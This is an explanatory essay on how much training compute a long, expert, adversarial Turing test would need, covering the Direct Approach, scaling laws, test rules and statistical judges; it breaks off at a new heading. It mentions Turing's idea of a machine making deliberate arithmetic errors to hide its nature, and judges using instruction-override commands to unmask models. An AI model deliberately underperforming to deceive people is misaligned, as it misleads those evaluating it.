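# How much compute it takes to pass a strong Turing test, and whether current scaling can supply it

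## What is being estimated

In the Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a witness and tries to work out whether it is a person or a computer program. For decades the debate about the test was mostly philosophical, over whether a machine that passed would really think. Now that programs write fluent text, there is also the practical question of how much computation a machine would need to pass. Existing programs already pass short, casual versions of the test, but nobody knows how much computation a strong Turing test would require. A strong test lasts for hours, with informed judges who actively try to expose the machine and human witnesses who do their best to come across as human.

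The main method for estimating the required compute is the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu developed it at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and described it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). The method uses how well a program predicts human text to derive how much of the program's own text a judge would have to read before recognizing that a machine wrote it.

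### Turing's game and his guess at the hardware

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who types questions to both and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Typing hides voice and appearance, while the questions can cover almost any human activity. In the usual modern version, the judge talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

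The machine may pretend to be less capable than it is. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it.

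Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Guessing gives 50%, so a machine could meet this standard and still be identified in most games. He was far less hopeful about a harder version of the game. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recalls a 1952 BBC broadcast in which he said that success with "no questions barred" was at least 100 years away. The easier forecast came true some 25 years late. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute games. The 1952 forecast concerns a strong test, and the earliest date it allows is 2052.

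Turing also guessed how much hardware the game would need, apparently the first such estimate. He expected a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to be enough, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more, "at any rate against a blind man". Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, but he favoured the low end and supposed that most of it held visual impressions. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000. He was not worried about speed, because the machine parts that corresponded to nerve cells already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

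Turing's storage figure looks low now. Llama 3.1, which did about as well as the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, thousands of times Turing's figure, though a smaller model might have done as well. Turing thought the main obstacle was programming, which he estimated would take sixty people fifty years at his own pace of a thousand digits a day. He therefore suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. Developers now do something close to that, and the teaching takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Turing gave no figure for this arithmetic, which is a larger gap in his estimate than the low storage figure.

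### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Some papers, such as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), count in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs if it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds).

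A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Suppose a typed interview lasts two hours and the witness writes about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. If the witness is a model, the compute it needs falls into two categories.

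Training compute is the total FLOP that developers spend to train the model. As *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains, each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes 6 in total. Hence the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026) applies it to several openly available models. The result is 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion parameters, 9 trillion training tokens) and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens). *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

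Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model, in this case during the conversation. Only the 2 FLOP per parameter per token apply, so Qwen3-8B would need about 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP to generate its 2,000 tokens. This excludes the compute for processing the judge's messages. Training the model took about fifty billion times as much, so most estimates focus on training, although a model that generates long private reasoning before each reply would use much more compute during the test.

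Raw FLOP counts from different years also aren't directly comparable, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2022, a run of 10^25 FLOP today is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in 2022.

### Loss, and the part of it that scale can remove

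The link between compute and imitation is the loss, the average surprise of a model that predicts human text. The surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given it, in units called nats. Take a person's text of just two tokens:

- The model gave the first token a probability of 50%: −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats.
- It gave the second a probability of 1%: −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats, so the loss is the average, 2.65 nats per token.

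A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because people are not fully predictable, even to someone who knows them well. The irreducible loss is the part that would remain with unlimited scale. The reducible loss is the rest. It measures how far the model's behavior differs from human behavior at each token, and a judge can use that difference to identify the model.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from training compute. The Direct Approach uses the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which usually goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

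L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to many smaller training runs. As N and D grow, the two fractions approach zero but never reach it. Barnett points out in his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that, on a naive reading, matching human text would therefore take infinite compute. He instead places human-level performance a small distance above E. That distance depends on how long and how closely somebody examines the text, so the compute estimate depends heavily on the details of the test.

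The Chinchilla fit gives E as 1.69 nats per token, about as much uncertainty as a free choice among five or six equally likely tokens. A reader who commented under *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that this is only the limit for one architecture, one way of training and one body of text, and need not have anything to do with human level. That is correct about where the number comes from, but independent estimates of the unpredictability of English give some support for treating it as a measure of human unpredictability. Liu converts 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with these estimates. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess texts letter by letter and arrived at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. A later extrapolation from text compression gave 0.5 to 0.9. The Chinchilla figure falls at the low end of this combined range, so it is a plausible but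 imprecise stand-in for human unpredictability.

### Why anyone wants the number

The requirement is estimated in FLOP because FLOP can be converted into chips, electricity and money, whereas "human-like" is a vague property that people can dispute indefinitely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that data centres drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts can support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^28 FLOP would be within their reach and one of 10^35 would be far beyond it. Liu calculates that a scaled-up GPT whose scientific papers passed for human work would cost about 200 years of global GDP, and he takes it as virtually certain that the first AI of general human ability won't be a bigger GPT. His calculation assumes that the Chinchilla law holds up to that scale and that methods don't change.

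Forecasters want the number as one of several inputs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines it with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to give a year-by-year probability that somebody trains a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Jones and Bergen have a more immediate interest. They regard the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which matters for both jobs and fraud.

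### From imitation to ability

Forecasts about jobs or science need a further assumption that the test itself does not, which Barnett and Besiroglu state as "indistinguishability implies competence". Under this assumption, if skilled observers cannot reliably tell a model's long and novel output from that of human experts, the model must be at least as capable as those experts. In their example, a model that writes large new programs resembling human ones in every relevant respect, including whether they compile and work, has learned to program, at least in a functional sense.

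A system can be highly competent and still be distinguishable from a person. An expert can tell a superhuman Go program's play from a human's. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a calculating machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but this would not show that he cannot think. Current models have the opposite problem, because they can be identified by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen found that judges were among the most accurate when they went by what a witness did not know, so a model has to feign ignorance of things that few people know.

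The method gives an upper limit on the compute needed for competent work. Compute sufficient for work indistinguishable from a human's is also sufficient for competent work, but competence may well take less. Barnett says this in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, and Nuño Sempere, in a review of the Direct Approach, calls the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which assumes that scaling laws continue as they have. The possibility of needing less compute is less reassuring for the Turing test itself, because a machine that becomes brilliant with less compute by a less human route still has to pass for a person.

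Even in the direction that Barnett and Besiroglu rely on, the implication depends on how good the judge is. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) cites critics, from Ned Block in 1981 onwards, who argue that success reflects human cultural and stylistic habits more than general capability. The five-minute games partly support these critics, since judges explained their verdicts by style and the flow of conversation much more often than by knowledge or reasoning. As evidence on the other side, Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models play the game against each other, with each model judging which player was a second copy of itself and which was a rival imitating it. The ranking broadly agreed with standard tests of ability, and the models that acted as judges asked about science and logic more often than human judges do.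 Success at imitation therefore seems to track ability when the judge probes for ability, and a strong test requires such a judge.

Another, older objection is that a machine could pass by looking up ready-made replies in a gigantic store of conversations. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing and the mathematician Max Newman answered this in the 1952 broadcast with an argument about compute, saying that such a search might take "thousands of millions of years".

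Estimates so far vary widely. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution for transformative AI gives some probability to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest known training runs have already used, and it extends past 10^35. Ajeya Cotra's earlier model, which rests on comparisons with brains and evolution, spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Much of the width in the Direct Approach comes from compounding uncertainties about the length of the test, the skill of the judge, and how the scaling law behaves far beyond any model trained so far.

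## Fixing the test that has to be passed

The compute estimate depends on the rules of the test, which are a matter of choice. Liu treats the conversation as a statistical test that runs until the judge has enough evidence, so halving a model's reducible loss doubles the length of conversation it can pass. A two-hour test is 24 times as long as a five-minute one, so at the same typing rate a model would need about a twenty-fourth of the reducible loss to be as likely to escape detection by the same judge. Under a scaling law such as Chinchilla's, each halving of that loss multiplies the compute required. The requirement also depends on the choice of judges, human witnesses and pass mark.

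### Four sets of rules

Most recent experiments use a five-minute format. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026, journal version) describes the usual form, in which a layperson types to a human and a machine at once on a split screen. Messages are limited to 300 characters, and the machine delays its replies so that its speed does not reveal which one it is. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version, but left tests of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for accuracy to future work.

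*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is the closest thing to a strong Turing test with written rules. "Long" means the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means all the judges and human witnesses have an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges and human witnesses try their best to make the AI fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses.

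The oldest of these tests settles a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, made through Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by 2029, and Kapor bet against it. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

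Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) includes another two-hour test as one of several requirements. The system must "reliably" pass an adversarial test in which participants can send each other images and audio files as well as text. It must also answer questions well across many fields.

| Test | Time | Judges | Human witnesses | Medium | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
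| Common test, as run by Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes, shared between two witnesses | One layperson per game | One layperson, trying to seem human | Text | Judges do no better than chance over many games |
| Long, informed, adversarial test on Metaculus | At least 2 hours | AI experts, number open | AI experts, trying to make the machine fail | Any that allows natural language | Half the judges rate the machine above 20% of the humans |
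| Long Bets wager, rules from Kurzweil | 2 hours per interview | Three, chosen by a committee | Three, strangers to the judges | Text | Machine fools two of three judges and ranks level with or above two of the three humans |
| "First general AI system" on Metaculus | 2 hours | Adversarial, number open | Number open | Text, images, audio | "Reliably" passes, with no figure given |

### Judges, witnesses and media

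*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) quotes Turing's 1952 remark that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines, and its experiment excluded computer science and philosophy students for this reason. The long Metaculus test uses expert judges, which makes it harder to pass. A judge who has studied a model's transcripts knows which phrases it overuses and needs less text to recognise them.

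Some evidence suggests that general familiarity with language models doesn't help judges much. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted a judge's accuracy. However, the judges rated their own knowledge, and nobody had prepared them for the particular model they faced. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried commands meant to override the model's instructions, and an expert would probably try both. But few judges used these tactics, and the better judges may simply have preferred them.

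The wager also limits the tools judges can use. Kurzweil defines a human as a person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and he counts using an external computer as enhancement. A judge therefore could not paste the witness's replies into a language model to check how predictable they were. The Metaculus definitions do not mention such aids. A judge who had them would come much closer to an ideal statistical judge, so the machine would need a lower loss to pass.

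Adding judges also makes a test harder to pass, and how much harder depends on whether they confer. If each of three judges independently has a 70% chance of identifying the machine, a majority will identify it 78% of the time. If the judges pool their transcripts before deciding, each has three times as much text to work with.

The human witnesses set the standard that the machine has to meet. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-minute online game in which many people pretended to be bots for fun. Players recognised a human partner only 73% of the time. Such witnesses make the test easy for a machine. The long Metaculus test guards against this by telling the human witnesses that they fail if the machine passes. In the wager, all candidates may invent their life histories, which helps the machine because it has no real one.

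Instructions to the machine can also bias the comparison. Jones and Bergen told their best-performing models to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but gave the human witnesses no persona. They acknowledge that people given the same instructions might have matched the best model.

Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) stresses that the parties exchange only text. This suits the Direct Approach, because the Chinchilla law describes text prediction. If a judge can send a photograph or ask for a voice message, the machine needs abilities that its loss on text does not measure, and an estimate based on that loss would leave out the compute they require. The long Metaculus test accepts a text-only format, so the estimate can apply to it. An estimate for the "first general AI system" test would need additional scaling laws for images and sound.

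### What the pass marks demand

In the common test, the machine passes if judges do no better than chance. This is a null result, and a small or careless experiment can produce one even when the machine is easy to spot. Suppose judges can identify a machine 70% of the time and an experiment has ten games. By the usual standard, judges beat chance only if guessing would do as well less than 5% of the time, which takes at least nine correct answers in ten games. Judges with 70% accuracy get that many only about 15% of the time, so the machine would pass about 85% of such experiments.

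Running more games reduces the problem. For an 80% chance of detecting the judges' advantage, an experiment needs roughly 40 games if they are right 70% of the time, 150 if they are right 60% and 600 if they are right 55%. Even the larger studies leave some doubt. Among the undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's study, Llama 3.1 won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%.

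A null result can also mean that the judges were not paying attention. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a weak control. Judges took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they were doing more than guessing. This shows that judges can detect a crude program, but it is weaker evidence that they can detect a subtle difference. A strong test should also include a control closer to the candidate, such as the previous version of the same model. If judges can't identify the previous version either, their failure to identify the new one means little.

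Jones and Bergen also tested whether the machine beat the human witnesses, which requires finding a significant difference instead of failing to find one. Inattentive judges alone would not explain a machine winning significantly more than half its games. But such a machine is also distinguishable from people, because judges who learned of the pattern could reverse their verdicts and be right most of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, so some people would also win most of their games. This is reasonable for short games with laypeople, but a judge who has seen the earlier results could use the pattern to identify the machine.

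Other experimenters have read a pass mark into Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. On this reading, a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. The organisers of a 2014 event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled 33%. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing was making a forecast, not setting a criterion. They prefer the benchmark from his original game, which is how often judges are wrong when a man imitates a woman. Their judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This benchmark may therefore differ little from the 50% mark in practice, but because it has its own sampling error, each of the two games needs about twice as many trials as a simple comparison with chance.

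The pass mark in the long Metaculus test is much more lenient than it looks. There are five human witnesses, and the machine satisfies a judge if it seems more human than at least one of them. It passes if it satisfies half the judges. Judges who guessed at random among the six witnesses would pick the machine as the likeliest impostor 17% of the time, and it can pass even if they pick it three times as often. If half the judges rank it fifth out of six and the other half rank it last, it passes despite winning only 10% of its head-to-head comparisons with people. ELIZA won 23% when the judges were lay people. The test is hard because of the expertise and effort of the people in it, so an estimate that keeps the pass mark but assumes ordinary judges would greatly understate the compute needed.

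Metaculus does not fix the number of judges either. A machine that each judge has a 70% chance of ranking last would pass a panel of four about 35% of the time and a panel of a hundred almost never. The question counts the first credible report of a pass, so repeated attempts with small panels could eventually succeed by luck. The only protection against this is that the site's administrators have to accept the test as well designed.

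The wager has the same weakness, because the computer has to fool only two of the three judges. A computer that fools each judge 30% of the time would fool at least two of them in about 22% of trials. The second condition makes a lucky pass less likely. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. If a perfect imitation left the judges ranking at random, it would meet this condition more than half the time, because ties count in its favour, but it would still fail often.

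### From two hours to 2,000 tokens

The Direct Approach measures the length of a test in tokens, because the judge's evidence comes from what the witness writes. In the game that Jannai and colleagues ran, each side usually sent four or five messages in two minutes, with a limit of 100 characters per message. If a typical message has 7 to 10 tokens, a player writes about 30 to 50 tokens per game. At that rate, a player would write 1,800 to 3,000 tokens in two hours. The running example uses 2,000 tokens for a one-to-one text interview with an informed judge.

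Other experiments suggest that this is about right, or slightly high. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), people chatted in pairs. Each person sent 12 messages, and the pairs were told to finish within eight to ten minutes. At that pace a witness would send 144 to 180 messages in two hours, or roughly 1,400 to 1,800 tokens at ten tokens per message. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, each witness sent about 11 messages, which comes to only about 900 tokens in two hours. But their judges were handling two conversations at once, and a judge with a single witness could go up to twice as fast.

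A faster witness who types 60 words a minute for half of the two hours writes 3,600 words, or about 4,800 tokens. By Liu's rule, the machine would then need a reducible loss 2.4 times lower than in the running example. The machine could write less, but short answers may look evasive to a judge who asks for detail. Under a time limit, long answers also help the machine by leaving the judge less time for questions, which Temtsin and colleagues call "stealing time". The judge gets more text but has less control over its subject.

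Tokens from several sessions can be added together only if the same judge reads them all or the judges share what they have read. Ten two-hour interviews with one judge would provide 20,000 tokens. In one trial of the Long Bets wager, the computer writes about 6,000 tokens, but the judges vote separately and each has read only 2,000. The Metaculus wording could reduce how much each judge reads, because it requires two hours with "judges" in the plural. If four judges split the two hours, each would see about 500 tokens.

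Lay judges stop much earlier when they can choose when to stop. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their games against the machine took 14 minutes on average, while those between a man and a woman took 24. At the pace of the running example, each witness would produce about 230 tokens in 14 minutes and 400 in 24 if the judge gave each one full attention, and fewer if the judge held both conversations at once. Judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games, but they probably spent longer on difficult cases, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

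## From the length of the test to the required prediction error

In the running example, the judge sees about 2,000 tokens of the witness's text. Barnett and Besiroglu convert this kind of length into a limit on the model's reducible loss by calculating how quickly the best possible judge would gather evidence that the witness is a machine.

### How an ideal judge decides

Liu simplifies the test to a judge who asks nothing and reads a single stream of text, which is equally likely to come from a person or a machine. At every token, this ideal judge compares how probable the token was if the machine is writing with how probable it was if a person is. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the current odds by this ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Suppose the witness writes "I burnt the toast",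 with these invented probabilities:

| Token | If a person is writing | If the machine is writing | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6% | 8% | 1.33 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| burnt | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| the | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| toast | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | +0.69 | +0.58 |

A total of 0.58 corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 that the witness is a machine. A judge who wants 10-to-1 odds before giving a verdict keeps reading until the total reaches +2.30 (machine) or −2.30 (person), because ln 10 is 2.30. At those odds, about one verdict in eleven will be wrong.

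The statistician Abraham Wald analysed this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. No equally reliable test of the same stream needs fewer tokens on average. The total drifts slowly towards the correct answer, and it fluctuates a lot along the way because many of a machine's tokens look slightly more human than machine-like.

### From evidence to loss

The speed of the drift depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p(x) is the probability that a person writes token x and q(x) the probability that the machine does, then

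D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This is the average evidence per token in favour of "person" when a person really is writing. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If people answer a question "yes" and "no" equally often, while the machine answers "yes" 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats. At that rate, the judge needs about 110 such answers to reach 10-to-1 odds.

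The same number appears in the machine's loss. As a predictor of human answers, the machine has an average surprise of 0.71 nats. Even a perfect predictor would have 0.69, because people's answers are unpredictable to that extent. This unavoidable part is the entropy, and the remaining 0.02 is the KL divergence. In general:

loss = entropy of human text + KL divergence

If the irreducible loss in a scaling law equals the entropy, the reducible loss equals the KL divergence. Dividing the total that the judge needs by the average evidence per token then gives Liu's rule:

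tokens to a verdict ≈ ln(odds) / reducible loss

For 10-to-1 odds and 2,000 tokens, the reducible loss is 2.30 / 2,000, or about 0.00115 nats per token. A model at this limit gives each token of human text, on a geometric average, a probability only about 0.1% lower than a perfect predictor would. If the judge requires 99-to-1 odds, the limit doubles to 0.0023, because a more cautious judge needs more text.

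The rule leaves out cases where the total reaches the wrong threshold. Barnett and Besiroglu include them in a longer formula. With 10-to-1 odds, it replaces 2.30 with about 1.88, the average total in favour of the truth when the judge stops. A model with a reducible loss of 0.00115 then lasts about 1,640 tokens on average, and would need a loss of 0.00094 to last 2,000. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the running example will use 0.00115.

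A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that people are far worse than GPT models at predicting tokens, so a low loss cannot indicate human-level ability. Barnett replied that the method concerns whether people can tell long stretches of machine text from human text, which has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. Someone who is very bad at guessing the next word still writes text that reads as human.

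A more serious difficulty is that the irreducible loss may not equal the entropy of natural language. One objection is that the fitted constant E describes only one architecture and one way of training. Barnett replied that E should approach the entropy if the range of possible models is wide enough, but he conceded that real models probably fall short of this, partly because they can use only a limited amount of earlier text.

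A strong test requires such precision that even a tiny gap between E and the true entropy matters. The Chinchilla fit gives E as 1.69, and Liu notes that it comes without error bars. If the true entropy is 1.68, a model of this kind would keep a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token however large it became, and an ideal judge would identify it in about 230 tokens. Rounding E to two decimal places can alone introduce an error of up to 0.005 nats, more than four times the allowance in the running example. The scaling law could therefore predict that a model meets the limit when no model of its type could.

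### k-performance, and what it means to pass

Barnett and Besiroglu define the k-performance of a model as the average number of samples a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert at the same task. For text, a sample is a token. The definition refers to a particular judge, who may have special tools or unlimited time.

Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program with a k-performance of 250 against a grandmaster, meaning that the grandmaster needs to see 250 of the program's moves, on average, to tell its play from another grandmaster's. Almost all games end sooner, so the program would be hard to identify in any one game. They therefore expect it to play about as well as a grandmaster or better. The compute needed to reach 250 would then be an upper bound on the compute needed for grandmaster-level chess. They suggest making such estimates for noughts and crosses,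 chess and Go, and comparing them with the compute that programs actually needed to master these games.

For a single two-hour interview, the corresponding k-performance is about 2,000 tokens. An ideal judge would still do better than guessing against a model at that level. When each token carries only a little evidence, the total evidence roughly follows a normal distribution whose variance is twice its mean. If the model's reducible loss is 0.00115 and the judge reads all 2,000 tokens before choosing, the mean is 2.3 nats and the judge is right about 86% of the time. The loss has to fall to about 0.00028 to hold the judge to 70%, the figure in Turing's prediction, and to about 0.000016, roughly a seventieth of 0.00115, to hold the judge to 55%.

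The 10-to-1 odds are Liu's rule of thumb, not the pass mark of any particular test. If passing means that judges do no better than chance, the machine has to predict much better than the rule implies. But it can predict less well when the judges are human, because they need more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu call this ratio the slowdown factor.

### Evidence that arrives unevenly

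Wald's basic analysis treats samples as independent, but each word in a conversation depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a stationary and ergodic process. Stationary means the probabilities are the same wherever one starts reading, and ergodic means any sufficiently long text shows the statistics of all texts. Under these assumptions, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem implies that the average evidence per token approaches a constant as the text gets longer, so the rule holds approximately for long texts.

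Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is neither stationary nor ergodic, because a word can depend on something said arbitrarily far back, but they consider the assumption a useful approximation. It seems reasonable for a long run of miscellaneous prose, but it is harder to justify for an interview. An interview isn't stationary, because it opens with greetings and moves on to probing questions. It isn't ergodic either, because each witness is one person, and a witness who grew up on a farm in Kerry will have that same background however long the interview runs.

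Liu deals with different kinds of speaker by splitting the population into types and applying the theorem to each type separately. This does not measure how well a model keeps to one type for two hours. A model could write plausible sentences throughout but, at token 1,900, contradict something from token 200. The contradiction might take up only a few tokens, and so have little effect on the average loss, but still decide the verdict.

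One commenter on Barnett's post argued that the two assumptions make human-level imitation look easier than it is, because what people write also depends on events that never appear in the text, such as those in the witness's own life in a Turing test. Another reader objected that important scientific papers go beyond everything in the training data. Barnett answered that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and he pointed to GPT-3.5's poetry as a sign that models can produce new things. This is a fair defence of the method as a forecast of ability, but it helps less with the Turing test, where the machine also has to match the way people write.

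Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, questions another assumption, that the judge's certainty is only just past the threshold when they stop reading. The assumption fails if a model is nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally makes a revealing mistake, like an image generator that draws people well except for their hands. Sempere does not expect the resulting error to be large, but an invented case shows that it could be for a strong test.

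Suppose a machine matches human writing exactly, except that it uses one odd phrase once in 1,000 tokens, while people use it once in a million. Treat the phrase as a single token. The machine's reducible loss is only about 0.001 nats per token, because its only error as a predictor is to put 0.1% of its probability on a phrase that people almost never use. By the rule, it should last about 2,300 tokens. But one appearance of the phrase multiplies the odds that the writer is a machine by 1,000, far past 10 to 1, and the phrase has an 86% chance of appearing within 2,000 tokens. An ideal judge would stop after about 900 tokens on average. The machine will therefore probably fail the interview, even though its loss is within the limit of 0.00115.

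### Reading the machine's own text

The invented case also shows a mismatch in the derivation. Developers measure loss on text that people wrote, which gives D(p‖q), the average evidence when a person is writing. When the witness is a machine, the judge collects evidence at the rate D(q‖p), with the two distributions swapped. Liu treats the two quantities as equal when the machine is close enough to human. In the yes-or-no example, both are about 0.02 nats. In the example with the odd phrase, D(q‖p) is about 0.006 nats, six times D(p‖q), even though the two distributions agree on 99.9% of tokens.

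Researchers in text and image generation had noticed the mismatch earlier. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) proposes D(q‖p) as the ideal measure when every sample has to pass a Turing test, and attributes some of that period's poor samples to training with the other divergence. *Triple-to-Text* (2019) splits D(q‖p) into two parts. The first measures how improbable the machine's text would be as human writing, and the second rewards variety. A judge who knew only how people write would score the first part alone, so a machine could do well by always choosing the most probable sentence. The ideal judge of the Direct Approach also knows how the machine writes, and would quickly recognise a machine that repeated itself in this way.

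Errors can also build up. When loss is measured, the model predicts each token from earlier text that a person wrote, but in an interview it also has to continue from its own earlier replies. After one strange reply, it may be in a situation that never occurs in human text, where the loss gives no information about what it will write next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) provides some theory for this step and reports that experiments have found this build-up of errors in arithmetic, path-finding and story generation.

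Part of their analysis gives a bound that holds for every judge who reads passively. Call the judge's advantage the probability of saying "machine" when a machine is writing, minus the probability of saying it when a person is. Cao and Vempala use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that the average advantage over k tokens cannot exceed

√( k × reducible loss / 2 )

if the model continues genuine text from the distribution it learned. The proof needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity. It uses the divergence that developers can measure, and it covers any build-up of errors within the k tokens because it compares whole stretches of text.

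This removes the KL-direction problem but requires a lower loss. With a loss of 0.00115 and 2,000 tokens, the formula gives 1.07, which guarantees nothing because an advantage cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing that no judge is right more than 70% of the time, an advantage of 0.4, requires a loss of at most 0.00016, which is about seven times stricter than the original rule.

The main theorem concerns judges with limited computing power. Both the model and the judge are recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The proof relies on the fact that a judge that can spot a difference can also help to correct it. If a judge has advantage a over k tokens, it can be used to build a somewhat larger network that makes the suspicious continuations less likely and lowers the loss by at least a²/4k nats per token. So if the best network of the next size up improves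 on the current one by less than this amount, no judge within the size and time limits can have an advantage as large as a. This guarantee doesn't require finding the judge or knowing how the model's text differs from human text. With probability at least 0.9, trying two network sizes is enough to find such a model.

The theorem gives a reason to expect that training on single tokens also produces coherence over long stretches, which the Direct Approach takes for granted. The size of the network grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document. But the result says little about the compute needed for a strong test:

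- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for each size, which real training does not guarantee. It also applies to recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers.
- The running time can grow exponentially with k, because the construction goes through every possible continuation. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^602 continuations of 2,000 tokens.
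- Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text the procedure needs, and a compute estimate depends on that.
- For k = 2,000 and an advantage of 0.1, the improvement to look for is about one millionth of a nat per token.

Cao and Vempala think the exponential running time is unavoidable for some kinds of text. Their example is a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small judge can check that the factors are prime and multiply them, but a model given only the number has to factor it, which is believed to be intractable. This case should not make a machine fail a Turing test, because human witnesses cannot factor large numbers either.

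### Judges who choose the questions

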